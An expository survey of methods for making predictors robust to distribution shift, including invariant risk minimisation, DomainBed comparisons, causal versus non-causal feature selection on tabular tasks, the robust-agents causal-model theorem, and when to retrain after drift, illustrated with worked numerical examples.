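Here only the colouring changes between environments, and colour is an effect of the label. Peters and colleagues note that interventions on effects can only rule those effects out as causes. To identify shape as a cause, the method would need an environment with a different mix of shapes, so that the share of each label changed too. For linear models with Gaussian noise, they prove that the method can identify all the direct causes if each feature is disturbed on its own in at least one environment, or if the noise of every feature changes at once in a single extra environment. A retailer with records from three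 towns can't be sure that they meet either condition.

The result can also be empty when the outcome's distribution does change. Suppose a lender records both monthly and annual salary, and salary affects default. Each salary variable passes on its own because both contain the same information, so neither appears in every passing subset. Small samples cause a similar problem because they weaken the test. It then rejects few subsets, which leaves fewer features common to all those that pass.

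An empty answer is not false, but a decision engine that relies on it can only predict the average outcome. The operator could instead use a few labelled cases from the target to choose one of the subsets that passed, such as shape. The later case of a new patient population covers this method.

Testing every subset is also slow. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, and the images in the IRM experiment had 392 input values. None of those values causes the label by itself, so the model has to learn the combinations of pixels that matter.

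### The IRM objective

IRM replaces the search over subsets with a search over representations. A representation Φ is a function, usually a neural network, that turns the raw inputs into new features, and a classifier w makes a prediction from them. If R_e is the average error in environment e, the objective is to

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, such that w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment

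The constraint excludes colour because the error measure is log loss, which depends on the probabilities the model assigns, not only on the label it predicts. The best colour-based classifier assigns the indicated label a probability of 80% in the first environment and 90% in the second, so no single colour-based classifier is best in both. With shape, the best probability is 75% in both environments.

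Checking the constraint exactly would mean refitting the classifier in every environment each time Φ changed. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation called IRMv1, in which Φ produces the prediction directly and w is a single number fixed at 1:

minimise Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (gradient of R_e(w × Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

The gradient measures whether scaling all the model's scores up or down would reduce the error in environment e. If it would, the model is not optimal there. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

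The penalty can be worked out by hand for a model that uses only colour and assigns its label the pooled probability of 85%. The model's score is the log-odds, ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, and the gradient is the score times the difference between the predicted and the true probability:

- environment 1: 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80) = +0.087
- environment 2: 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.90) = −0.087

The model is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second. ERM minimises the sum of the errors, and the two gradients cancel in that sum, so ERM leaves the scores unchanged. IRMv1 squares each gradient before adding them, which gives a penalty of 0.015. A shape-only model that predicts 75% has no penalty, but its total log loss is higher, at 1.12 against 0.85. IRMv1 therefore favours the shape model over this colour model only if λ is greater than about 19. With a smaller λ, it can learn much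 the same model as ERM.

A model that ignores its inputs and always predicts 50% also has no penalty, but the error term excludes it because its total log loss is 1.39.

IRM requires the average outcome given the representation to be the same in every environment but, unlike invariant causal prediction, allows the spread around that average to vary. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which X₁ causes Y, Y causes X₂, and Y is noisier in one of two environments. Invariant causal prediction rejects even the correct subset, X₁, because the variance of the errors differs between environments. ERM relies mostly on X₂, giving it a weight of 0.91 when the variance of Y's noise is 10 and 0.95 when it is 20. When X₁ is the only predictor, its weight is 1 in both environments, so IRM can identify it.

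### How many environments IRM needs

Two training environments were enough for the coloured digits. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee only for linear models, and it requires more environments as the number of inputs grows. They suggested that two would often be enough in practice.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) derives a sharper condition. In its model, the inputs are a function of invariant features, whose relationship with the label never changes, and d_e environmental features, whose relationship with the label varies between environments. The analysis assumes unlimited data from each of E environments. If the function is linear, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor when E > d_e. When E ≤ d_e, IRM's solution relies on environmental features, and a predictor that uses only those features can have a lower training error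 than the best invariant one.

An extension of the coloured digits example shows how this happens. Suppose each image also has a coloured border, which agrees with the label in 90% of images in the first environment and 80% in the second. The digit's colour agrees in 80% and 90%, independently of the border. Either signal alone fails the invariance test, but a rule that counts how many of the two indicate each label passes. When both indicate the same label, it is right 0.72/(0.72 + 0.02), or 97%, of the time in both environments. When they conflict, the count is tied and each label is equally likely in both environments. If a coin toss settles conflicts, the rule is right 85% of the time, so IRM selects it over shape. If each signal agrees with the label in only 10% of test images, accuracy falls to 10%.

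This example has two environments and two environmental features, so E is not greater than d_e. With a third environment, the coincidence would usually disappear. If a retailer has 30 features whose relationship with sales varies from town to town, the linear result requires data from at least 31 towns.

The problem is worse for nonlinear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that almost matches the best invariant one on the training data and has a nearly optimal IRM objective. In environments sufficiently unlike the training ones, it behaves like ERM on nearly every case. If the relationship between the environmental features and the label reverses, its accuracy is close to zero. IRM gives no protection against large shifts unless the training environments resemble the target, which is also when ERM works reasonably well.

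IRM has also performed poorly on other versions of the coloured digits. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used two colours for each label, in a ratio of 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other. The original IRM code did no better than ERM here, although a greyscale model worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) swapped the roles of the features, so that colour had the stable relationship with the label and shape did not. IRMv1's failures were more evident here than in the original version. Its success on the original task is therefore poor evidence that the penalty finds whichever feature is invariant.

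### DomainBed: equal tuning for every method

The way researchers choose λ can decide which method wins a comparison. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that many published comparisons used different networks and tuning procedures, and that some didn't explain how they had chosen their settings. The paper's test suite, DomainBed, gave every method the same conditions. The first version compared nine methods, including ERM and IRM, on seven image datasets. Each dataset had several environments, such as photographs and cartoons of the same kinds of object. The researchers held out each environment in turn for testing and tried 20 random settings per method. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

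They chose among the 20 settings in three ways:

- **Training validation:** accuracy on unused cases from the training environments.
- **Leave-one-out:** accuracy on a training environment that the model had not trained on, averaged over all of them.
- **Target validation:** accuracy on labelled cases from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid benchmark, because a real user of domain generalisation has no such cases.

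| Selection rule | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Best method, all datasets | ERM, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training validation | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Target validation | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. The best averages came from methods that match the distribution of learned features across environments, not from IRM.

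The coloured-digit results are not comparable with those from 2019 because they average over three choices of test environment. In two of these, the training data include the environment where colour usually indicates the wrong label. Colour then agrees with the label about half the time in the pooled training data, so using it does little to reduce ERM's training error.

The results show why IRM is hard to tune. If the training environments are the original two, validating on them favours models that follow colour, because colour is right 85% of the time there and shape only 75%. A small λ will therefore score better than a large one, so this way of choosing λ weakens the penalty meant to stop the model relying on colour. IRM had a clear advantage only when the researchers tuned it on labelled cases from the target. An operator with such cases could use them to correct the model directly.

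ERM also did better than earlier papers suggested. On four datasets it beat the best published averages by 0.8 to 2 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to larger networks, careful tuning and data augmentation (training on randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of the images). They caution that other methods might benefit from the same improvements, and question whether classifying cartoons after training on photographs is a realistic task. All seven datasets consist of images, so they give no direct evidence about the tables of customer or patient records that most decision engines use. The next case covers such data, including models restricted to causal features that people selected by hand.

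### What later work added

Later comparisons did not overturn DomainBed's 2020 finding. In 2022 Jiang and Veitch, whose own method appears below, concluded from DomainBed and WILDS (a 2021 collection of realistic shifts) that no method was best everywhere. Methods that worked well in one setting often did worse than ERM in another. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, cite three more studies from 2022 and report that invariance methods, feature matching and data augmentation have still not consistently beaten ERM under fair model selection.

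The one exception they report is that combining several models improves on ERM by a wide margin. One such method, SWAD, averages the weights of a single network from different points in its training. This approach does not look for invariant relationships.

Vuong and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing the necessary conditions for a predictor to work in every environment from the sufficient ones. The predictor must be the best available in each training environment, and its representation must keep all the information about the features that determine the outcome. These conditions become sufficient if the representation is also invariant, or if the training environments cover every combination of causal and environmental features. A few environments are not enough to check whether a representation is truly invariant, so a method that pushes for invariance may discard information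 needed to predict the outcome.

Suppose that either an animal's ears or its body shape is enough to identify it in every training photograph. A network that uses only the ears can be accurate and apparently invariant, but it fails on a target photograph where the ears are hidden. Several separately trained networks are more likely to include some that use the ears and some that use the body shape. Vuong and colleagues argue that this is why ensembles work. Their own method tries to align representations without losing such information, and it did better than the alternatives in all their experiments.

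Their account does not cover the coloured digits, however, because it assumes that environmental features add nothing to a prediction once the causal features are known. Colour does add something, because it depends on the label after the random flips, and shape contains no information about those flips. A shape-only model is therefore not the best predictor in either training environment, so it fails the first of their necessary conditions, although it is the one that works at test time. When an unstable feature contains real information about the outcome, a model has to give up some accuracy in the source to predict reliably in the target.

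### Predicting a cause from its effects

All these methods grew out of the idea that a predictor should rely on the causes of the outcome. But in anticausal prediction, such as detecting a tumour from a tissue image, the inputs may include no causes of the outcome. A model restricted to causes would then have no inputs and would give every patient the same probability.

The causal direction between image and label sometimes depends on where the labels come from. If a radiologist labels an X-ray by looking at it, the image causes the label. If the label comes from a biopsy, the disease causes both the image and the label. Arjovsky and colleagues use this distinction to argue that ERM should often work for tasks that imitate human labelling, where the relationship between image and label tends to be stable.

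Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, propose a method for predicting causes from effects. They assume that a background factor, Z, affects the inputs and that an unrecorded confounder, U, links Z to the outcome. In the tumour example, Z could be the way a laboratory stains its samples, and U could be a referral policy that sends high-risk patients to one laboratory. They also assume that only the distribution of U may differ between environments. This assumption rules out many shifts that invariant causal prediction allows, but it makes some effects of the outcome safe to use. The appearance of tumour cells remains informative if it does not depend on the staining.

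The method, ACTIR, learns two sets of features. One set, g(x), should depend only on the parts of the input that Z does not affect, and the other, h(x), only on the parts that it does. The prediction for environment e is

f_e(x) = g(x) + M_e h(x)

where M_e is a linear correction specific to that environment. During training, g must predict well on its own in every environment, and the corrected prediction must be as good as possible in each. Nobody needs to record Z or even know what it is. Instead, the method uses the fact that, under the assumed causal graph, g and h are independent among cases with the same outcome. It penalises a simple measure of dependence between them, along with a gradient penalty similar to IRM's.

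In a new environment without labels, the engine uses g alone. Once a few labelled cases arrive, it refits only a linear layer, which takes much less data than retraining the network. Jiang and Veitch compared this approach with ERM, IRM and MAML, a meta-learning method that trains a network to adapt in a few steps. In their version of the coloured digits, colour agreed with the label in 95% of images in one training environment, 70% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

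| Method | Coloured digits, no target labels | Coloured digits, 10 target labels | Tumours at a new hospital, no target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.2% | 27.3% | 70.8% |
| IRM | 60.0% | 60.2% | 71.6% |
| MAML | 22.2% | 75.0% | 70.2% |
| ACTIR | 70.3% | 85.3% | 77.7% |

With ten labels, ACTIR exceeded the 75% accuracy limit for any model that uses only shape. Colour indicates the wrong label in 90% of the test images, so a rule that reverses it is right 90% of the time, and ACTIR learned most of this rule from the ten labels. IRM gained almost nothing from the same labels.

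The coloured-digit result depends on favourable tuning. Jiang and Veitch chose the settings for every method on a separate environment where the relationship between colour and label had already reversed, with colour agreeing with the label in only 20% of images. An operator with such data would already know that colour was unreliable. The tumour test is more realistic, with three hospitals for training, a fourth for tuning and a fifth for testing. However, it covers only one target hospital, and the standard errors over five runs were between 1.7 and 2.8 points. The independence condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a method can satisfy it without having separated the stable features from the unstable ones. Jiang and Veitch give a counterexample in which the data violate the assumed causal structure and ACTIR fails.

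## Sixteen tabular tasks: whether causal features transfer better

Arjovsky and colleagues designed the coloured digits so that an unstable feature would mislead ERM. Ordinary records of patients, students or job-seekers may contain no feature as misleading. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether this was so in 16 prediction tasks based on such records. They sorted each task's features by hand according to whether they cause the outcome, trained models on different selections of features, and measured accuracy in an environment the models had not seen. In every task, models that used all the features were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the old environments and the new one.

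### Tasks and environments

Eight of the tasks concern health: diabetes, hypertension, sepsis, childhood lead exposure, hospital readmission, death in hospital, length of stay in intensive care, and use of health services. Five concern money and work: income, poverty, unemployment, food stamps, and public health insurance. The other three are about colleges, students' answers in an online learning tool called ASSISTments, and voting in US presidential elections.

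In each dataset, one variable divides the cases into environments, which Nastl and Hardt call domains. They held one or more domains out of training.

| Task | What separates the domains | Held-out domain | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Region of the US | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | Education | No high-school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
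| Voting | Region of the US | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hypertension | Body-mass index | Overweight or obese | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Diabetes | Race | Some racial groups | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Death in hospital | Insurance | Medicare patients | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| ASSISTments | School | Other schools | 15 | 13 | 9 |

A feature counted as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is very unlikely to affect it. For diabetes, these features were sex, education, marital status and past smoking. The broader "arguably causal" group also included features with a plausible effect on the outcome and those where causation may run both ways. Obesity, for instance, raises the risk of diabetes, but treating diabetes with insulin can cause weight gain. The full set added effects of the outcome, such as the high blood pressure that diabetes can cause, and features with no obvious causal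 link to the outcome.

Nastl and Hardt based the sorting on published research, and a doctor helped them with the intensive-care tasks. They accepted that the strict group would omit some real causes. For death in hospital, the strict group contained only age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, so a model restricted to it could not use the patient's vital signs.

### Training and selection

The models included three that combine many decision trees (XGBoost and two similar methods) and several kinds of neural network. Nastl and Hardt also tried methods for domain generalisation and five methods motivated by causality, including IRM. Eight of the tasks had enough training domains for these.

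They tried 50 settings for each method and feature set, and kept the setting with the best accuracy on held-out cases from the training domains. They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison. For each feature set, they reported the models that no other model beat on both in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy. This last step uses results from the target domain, which an operator would not have, but every feature set had the same advantage.

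### Accuracy in old and new domains

Nastl and Hardt present the accuracies in charts, so the figures below are approximate. Each range runs from the weakest predictor on the chart to the strongest, including a constant predictor that gives every case the more common label.

| Task | In-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Just under 70% to just over 80% | 60% to 80% |
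| Diabetes | 87% to 88% | 82.5% to 83.5% |
| Unemployment | 96.5% to 97.5% | 95% to 96% |

Models with all the features were at the upper end of these ranges. For income, the choice of features mattered a lot. For diabetes, no model was much better than the constant predictor, because most people don't have diabetes and the recorded features are weak predictors of who does. Balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight and is 50% for a constant predictor, reached only the mid-50s. The ranking of the feature sets was the same on this measure, but a lead of half a point on the diabetes task is weak evidence about causality.

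Models with the arguably causal features did at least as well as models with only the strict causal ones in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, the models with only the strict causal features did little beyond predicting the more common label.

The usual argument for causal features is stability, and a less accurate model could still lose less accuracy in a new domain. Nastl and Hardt therefore also compared the shift gap, which is out-of-domain accuracy minus in-domain accuracy. In seven tasks, models using all features lost significantly less accuracy than models using only causal features. The causal features had the smaller loss only in predicting death in hospital, because the model predicted that everyone would survive. The gaps for all features and for the arguably causal features were indistinguishable in 15 tasks.

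Five of the sixteen tasks had features that were plausibly effects of the outcome. Used alone, these features predicted no better than a constant in the old domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new one. But adding them to the causal features improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five tasks.

### Checking the sorting

The features were sorted by hand, so some may be misclassified. Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models, most of them to test for this. They removed causal features one at a time, and likewise added each remaining feature to the arguably causal set. They also drew 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks, which might have included a stable subset that transferred better than the full set, if one existed. No random subset transferred significantly better than the full set, except in ASSISTments.

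In that task, every subset that beat the full set lacked the feature recording which skill, such as rounding, a question tests. The skill certainly affects whether a student answers correctly, making it one of the clearest causes in the study. The mix of skills differed greatly between the training schools and the new ones. A model may therefore have learned little about skills that were common only in the new schools, but Nastl and Hardt leave the explanation open.

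Algorithms that search for causes did no better than sorting the features by hand. Nastl and Hardt ran invariant causal prediction, the subset-testing method of Peters and colleagues, on six tasks. In four, it found no set of features whose relationship with the outcome was the same in every domain. In one it identified no causes, and in the last, unemployment, it identified two features. The rejections suggest that the recorded features rarely satisfied the method's assumptions exactly, but they don't show that the relationships changed much, because with large samples the test can reject a relationship that changes only slightly. The five causal learning methods never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

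### Information in non-causal features

Suppose a clinic wants to flag patients who have a disease. Known risk factors divide its patients into three groups:

- 25% are at low risk, and 10% of them have the disease.
- 50% are at medium risk, and half of them have it.
- 25% are at high risk, and 90% of them have it.

A model that uses only risk factors is right 90% of the time in the outer groups and 50% in the middle one, or 70% overall. The clinic also records a symptom, an effect of the disease. In the source, the symptom is present in 80% of ill patients and absent in 80% of healthy ones in every risk group. The best rule ignores the symptom in the outer groups, where the risk factors are stronger evidence, and follows it in the middle group. Its accuracy is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 80%, or 85%.

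In the target domain, many patients take a medicine that affects the symptom, so the symptom's reliability as a predictor of the disease changes. The causes of the disease still affect it in the same way.

| Reliability of the symptom | Risk factors only | Risk factors and symptom |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (source) | 70% | 85% |
| 65% | 70% | 77.5% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 30% | 70% | 60% |

At 65%, the model with the symptom has lost 7.5 points and the causal model has lost none, but the model with the symptom is still better. Including the symptom does harm only when it is right less than half the time.

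This explains the first of Nastl and Hardt's findings. Their second, that the loss was no smaller with causal features, needs another explanation, because here the causal model loses nothing. The recorded causes may be incomplete.

For example, a lender might assess borrowers who all have the same income and debt. Of those whose employer is in financial trouble, 90% default, compared with 10% of the others, but the lender doesn't record employers' finances. In the source data, 20% of the borrowers have an employer in trouble, so 26% default. A model that uses only income and debt predicts that none of them will default, and it is right 74% of the time. In a recession, the share whose employer is in trouble rises to 60%, so 58% default and the model's accuracy falls to 42%.

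The lender also knows who has paid a phone bill late. Late payment doesn't cause default, but 90% of borrowers with a troubled employer pay late, compared with 10% of other borrowers. Predicting default only for late payers is right 82% of the time in both environments (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The non-causal feature eliminates the 32-point loss because it is a proxy for the missing cause.

Nastl and Hardt removed non-causal features one at a time and found some that may work this way. For income, accuracy in the new region fell when they removed either marital status or insurance from an employer. They suggest that such features reflect a person's social and economic circumstances. For hypertension, the state where a person lives probably plays a similar role.

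Causal mechanisms can also differ between places. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. Restricting a model to causal features does not protect it against such differences.

### Average and worst-case performance

The theory behind causal features concerns the worst case. Suppose the features include all the direct causes of the outcome, and that environments differ only through interventions on the features, which may be of any size. The parameters θ_causal of the true mechanism then satisfy

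θ_causal = argmin_θ sup_Q E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_θ(X))]

where ℓ is the error of a prediction and Q ranges over all the environments that such interventions can produce. For each possible model, the formula finds the environment where it does worst, and then chooses the model whose worst environment is least bad.

In the clinic, the symptom's reliability could fall to 0%, and the model that uses it would then be only 45% accurate. Using risk factors alone guarantees 70%, so it is better in the worst case. But if the clinic expects reliability to lie anywhere between 50% and 80%, with all values equally likely, using the symptom gives 77.5% accuracy on average. Discarding the symptom would lower expected accuracy by 7.5 points to protect against changes that the clinic doesn't expect.

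Nastl and Hardt ran simulations to find out how large a shift has to be before causal features become the best choice out of domain. They generated causes, effects and other related features from linear equations or random neural networks, trained models on 1,000 cases, and then shifted one part of the system by increasing amounts. Causal features did best out of domain only after a strong shift. The findings on real data are therefore compatible with the theory, and suggest that the shifts in these 16 tasks were too mild, or the recorded causes too incomplete, for its guarantee to be useful.

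Nastl and Hardt also offer the explanation that domains may be reweightings of one another, with the same kinds of case in different proportions. If the weights depend only on the features, this is covariate shift. The best possible predictor in one domain is then the best in all, and adding features cannot make it worse. For a model that uses only income and debt, the lender's recession is more than covariate shift, because the default rate changes among borrowers with the same income and debt.

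An operator can also choose a compromise between a model with all the features and one with only the causes. Anchor regression provides one for linear models, but the operator still has to judge how large a shift to guard against.

### Hidden confounding and the sign-consistency results

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) tried to explain Nastl and Hardt's findings in *When Shift Happens*, a paper presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. They attribute the findings to hidden causes that affect both the features and the outcome, and that are distributed differently in different environments. The troubled employers in the lending example are a cause of this kind.

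They used the same three feature sets on tabular datasets that Nastl and Hardt also studied. The accuracies below are averages over several datasets (the paper says eight in one place and six in another).

| Method | Causal, in → out | Arguably causal, in → out | All, in → out |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 81.2% → 69.9% | 84.8% → 76.7% | 85.2% → 77.0% |
| Neural network | 80.5% → 69.7% | 81.9% → 73.8% | 83.6% → 73.3% |
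| Group DRO | 80.9% → 69.6% | 83.8% → 73.5% | 78.4% → 72.3% |
| IRM | 67.9% → 61.2% | 68.2% → 63.0% | 71.2% → 64.9% |
| REx | 54.4% → 56.6% | 62.3% → 63.5% | 59.7% → 63.1% |

Group DRO minimises the error in the worst training environment, and REx penalises differences in error between environments. Each figure is an average over five randomly chosen settings, so the low scores of IRM and REx may partly be due to poor tuning.

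With XGBoost, moving from the strict causal features to the arguably causal ones raised out-of-domain accuracy by 6.8 points, and adding all the remaining features raised it by only another 0.3. For the neural network, Group DRO and REx, the full set was 0.5 to 1.2 points less accurate in new domains than the arguably causal set. Most of the strict causal models' shortfall therefore came from leaving out probable causes. These averages are good evidence against keeping only the features that are certainly causes, but little evidence against using every plausible cause and nothing else.

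To find out why larger sets helped, Reddy and colleagues broke down the information that a prediction Ŷ carries about the outcome Y. Let I(A; B) measure how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, let Φ be the model's representation of the features, and let E be the environment. One step of their derivation gives

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Φ; Y | E) + I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | Φ) − I(Φ; Y | Ŷ)

The first term, conditional informativeness, measures how much information the features provide about the outcome within an environment. The second measures how much the outcome's frequency varies between environments. The third, concept shift, measures how much the outcome still depends on the environment once the features are known. The last is the information in the representation that the prediction doesn't use.

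The sign-consistency metric measures how often these terms move in the expected direction when a model gets more features. For each term, it is the share of comparisons in which the term rises (if it has a plus sign) or falls (if it has a minus sign) when accuracy improves.

Concept shift scored between 0.89 and 0.94 for all five methods, so it nearly always fell when accuracy rose. Conditional informativeness scored 0.89 for XGBoost, 0.78 for IRM, 0.75 for the neural network and 0.69 for Group DRO. It scored 0.64 for REx, according to *When Shifts Happen*, the conference slides by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues. These results fit the idea that extra features both add information and stand in for hidden causes. But the metric only counts the direction of each change, so it doesn't measure how much either one contributed to accuracy.

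Some of the underlying estimates are also impossible. For seven of the eight datasets, Reddy and colleagues report a concept shift of about 2 on the original features, but the outcomes are yes/no labels, and no variable can supply more than one bit of information about a yes/no label. The direction of a change may still be right if the error in the estimates is constant, but reporting the scores to two decimal places overstates their reliability.

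Reddy and colleagues also argue that, under hidden confounding, models should learn relationships specific to each environment instead of a single invariant one. Their proof requires that knowing the outcome never weakens the statistical link between features and environment. This isn't true when the outcome almost reveals the hidden cause, because knowing the outcome then removes most of the link.

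Their simulations support a more modest claim. In one, the outcome rose with a feature within every environment, but regression on the pooled data showed it falling because a hidden cause differed between environments. Adding summary statistics of each environment's features recovered the correct direction, and adding a proxy for the hidden cause improved the predictions further.

### Robust agents and causal models

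*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent whose regret stays low under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. An agent here is any system that chooses a decision D to maximise a utility U, which includes decision engines. The theorem seems to conflict with Nastl and Hardt's study, published the same year.

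The shifts in the theorem are local interventions. Each one changes a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as setting it to zero or adding one to it. A mixture applies different local interventions with given probabilities, for example setting the variable to zero in a third of cases and leaving it unchanged in the rest. The agent must have low regret under every such mixture.

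Richens and Everitt make these further assumptions:

- The decision doesn't affect any variable in the environment that in turn affects utility. They call such a decision unmediated.
- The best policy isn't the same under every distribution of the environment's variables. This is equivalent to the agent not observing everything relevant to the utility.
- The model of the environment includes all common causes of its variables, and each variable has a finite number of possible values.
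- The utility function is known.

The result holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how much utility varies but never its average. Such a variable does not affect the best decision, so it cannot be inferred from the agent's choices.

### How decisions reveal a causal model

In the proof, an observer can ask what the agent would do under any of the shifts, and reconstructs the causal model from the answers. For example, suppose the retailer from the background section gains 6 points by offering a discount to a price-sensitive customer and loses 4 by offering it to a loyal one. The engine can't tell the two types apart, so it offers the discount to everyone or to nobody. The observer knows these payoffs but not the share p of price-sensitive customers.

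1. The expected gain from offering the discount is 10p − 4, so the best engine offers it when p is above the break-even share of 40%.
2. The observer asks about shifts that make a random fraction r of customers loyal. The price-sensitive share is then (1 − r)p.
3. The observer increases r until the engine stops offering the discount. If this happens at r = 1/3, then (2/3)p = 40%, so p is 60%.
4. The observer repeats the test with every customer moved to a student district. If the engine now stops at r = 1/2, the share is 80%, so living in the district makes customers more price-sensitive. If it still stops at 1/3, the district has no such effect, even if price-sensitive customers are commoner there in the shop's records.

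The fourth step distinguishes causation from correlation using only the engine's choices. In the general proof, Richens and Everitt use switching points like these to recover the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence utility, including ones the agent never observes.

Real engines make mistakes, so a second theorem allows regret of up to δ. If the retailer's engine may lose up to 0.5 points per customer, it can switch when the price-sensitive share is anywhere between 35% and 45%. An observer who assumes it switches at 40% could then estimate the share at anywhere from 53% to 69%, when the true share is 60%. In general, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect. A third theorem gives the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find policies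 with small regret.

Here, "learned a causal model" means only that the agent's policies, taken together, contain enough information to reconstruct the model. The theorem doesn't establish that the agent stores the model in any recognisable form or reasons with it. It also doesn't establish where the knowledge comes from. If the agent receives data from each new environment, those data can supply part of it.

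The theorem does limit what any training method can guarantee. Feature-label pairs from one source generally aren't enough to determine whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. Without further assumptions or data, a method trained only on such pairs therefore can't guarantee good decisions under every shift in both cases.

### Later extensions

Many decision engines violate the first assumption, because a treatment changes the patient's condition and the condition determines the benefit. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such mediated decisions, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites later work that makes this extension. The paper itself deals with an agent that isn't told what has changed. The agent represents possible shifts as interventions and continually estimates both its current situation and which shift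 has occurred. The paper proves that for plans of limited length, the value of the best plan keeps the mathematical shape that standard planning algorithms for partly observed environments rely on.

Extracting a causal model from a working agent is still impractical. Matteo Ceriscioli, an Oregon State University doctoral student who works on these questions, said in the AIhub interview *Causal models for decision systems* (2026) that the existing algorithm is mainly part of a proof and that no scalable version exists yet.

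### Selecting features and knowing mechanisms

The study and the theorem are compatible because they concern different tasks.

| | Nastl and Hardt | Richens and Everitt |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts | The observed shift in each of 16 datasets | Every mixture of local interventions |
| After the shift | The model stays fixed | The decision rule may change |
| Measure of success | Accuracy | Regret |
| Use of causal knowledge | To decide which features to discard | To work out the best decision under each shift |

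A causal model also differs from a model restricted to causal features. In the clinic example, a causal model includes the symptom and describes how the disease produces it. When the symptom's reliability falls to 30%, an engine updated with the new reliability can reverse its rule in the middle group and treat the symptom as a sign of health. It is then right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the old rule. Using risk factors alone gives 70% however reliable the symptom is. So the theorem doesn't justify discarding non-causal features when the engine can learn how they change.

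Neither result shows which features to use when estimating the effect of an action. All 16 of Nastl and Hardt's tasks involve only prediction. A retailer estimating the effect of a discount should generally leave out whether the customer visited the shop after receiving it, even if that predicts purchases well. If the discount works by bringing people into the shop, comparing only customers who visited would hide much of its effect.

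Nastl and Hardt mention a medical case where causal knowledge matters for the decision. In the 1990s, researchers used records from 78 American hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. Patients with a history of asthma had a lower death rate than others, but only because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A model using all the features could predict their survival accurately at any hospital with the same policy, but an engine that acted on the prediction would send them home without the care that had kept them alive. Selecting causal features would not prevent this mistake, because asthma did affect survival in those hospitals through the treatment it triggered.

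## Data streams that drift: what retraining can and cannot repair

The models in Nastl and Hardt's study stayed fixed once trained, but operators usually respond to change by refitting their models on newer records, either on a schedule or when errors rise. A refit helps only after the new conditions have produced enough outcomes, and refitting more often does little to make those outcomes arrive sooner.

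### The parts of the cold-start gap

Suppose a competitor's price cut changes how a shop's customers respond to discounts. The shop has five kinds of customer, and each day it offers the discount to 50 people at random, ten of each kind. To estimate the discount's effect on each kind with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, it needs 1,000 treated customers of each kind, or 5,000 in total, and at least as many untreated ones. The shop counts purchases over the 30 days after an offer, so it learns each outcome a month after making the offer.

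| Part of the gap | Monthly refits | Weekly refits |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering 5,000 treated cases | 100 days | 100 days |
| Waiting for the last outcomes | 30 days | 30 days |
| Waiting for the next refit | up to 30 days | up to 7 days |
| Total | up to 160 days | up to 137 days |

Changing from monthly to weekly refits shortens the gap by at most 23 days, and even nightly refits leave a gap of 130 days. Making 200 random offers a day would save 75 days, because the shop would have its 5,000 cases after 25 days. The extra offers lose money if the discount no longer pays, so the shop has to weigh that loss against a shorter gap.

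The shop doesn't have to wait for all 5,000 cases. On day 60 it has outcomes for 300 treated customers of each kind, but an estimate from these outcomes alone has a standard error of 3.5 points. Adding the old records would reduce the noise but also pull the estimate back towards the old effect.

Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026), in *When to Retrain after Drift*, propose a test of whether the data since a sudden change are sufficient for a refit. It predicts each new observation from the earlier ones since the change, giving an observation at distance r the weight exp(−θr). A larger θ concentrates the weight on close neighbours. The test recommends a refit when two conditions hold:

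- Increasing θ never increases the total prediction error, which suggests that similar situations now lead to similar next steps.
- Enough observations still carry weight at the largest θ. The measure is (Σw)²/Σw², which must exceed a multiple of the number of features.

On time series from four fields, refitting at the recommended moment did at least as well as refitting after the best fixed amount of data. The test relies on each reading depending on the one before, so it suits data from machines better than data from customers who each appear once. Each prediction is also for the next reading, so there is no outcome lag.

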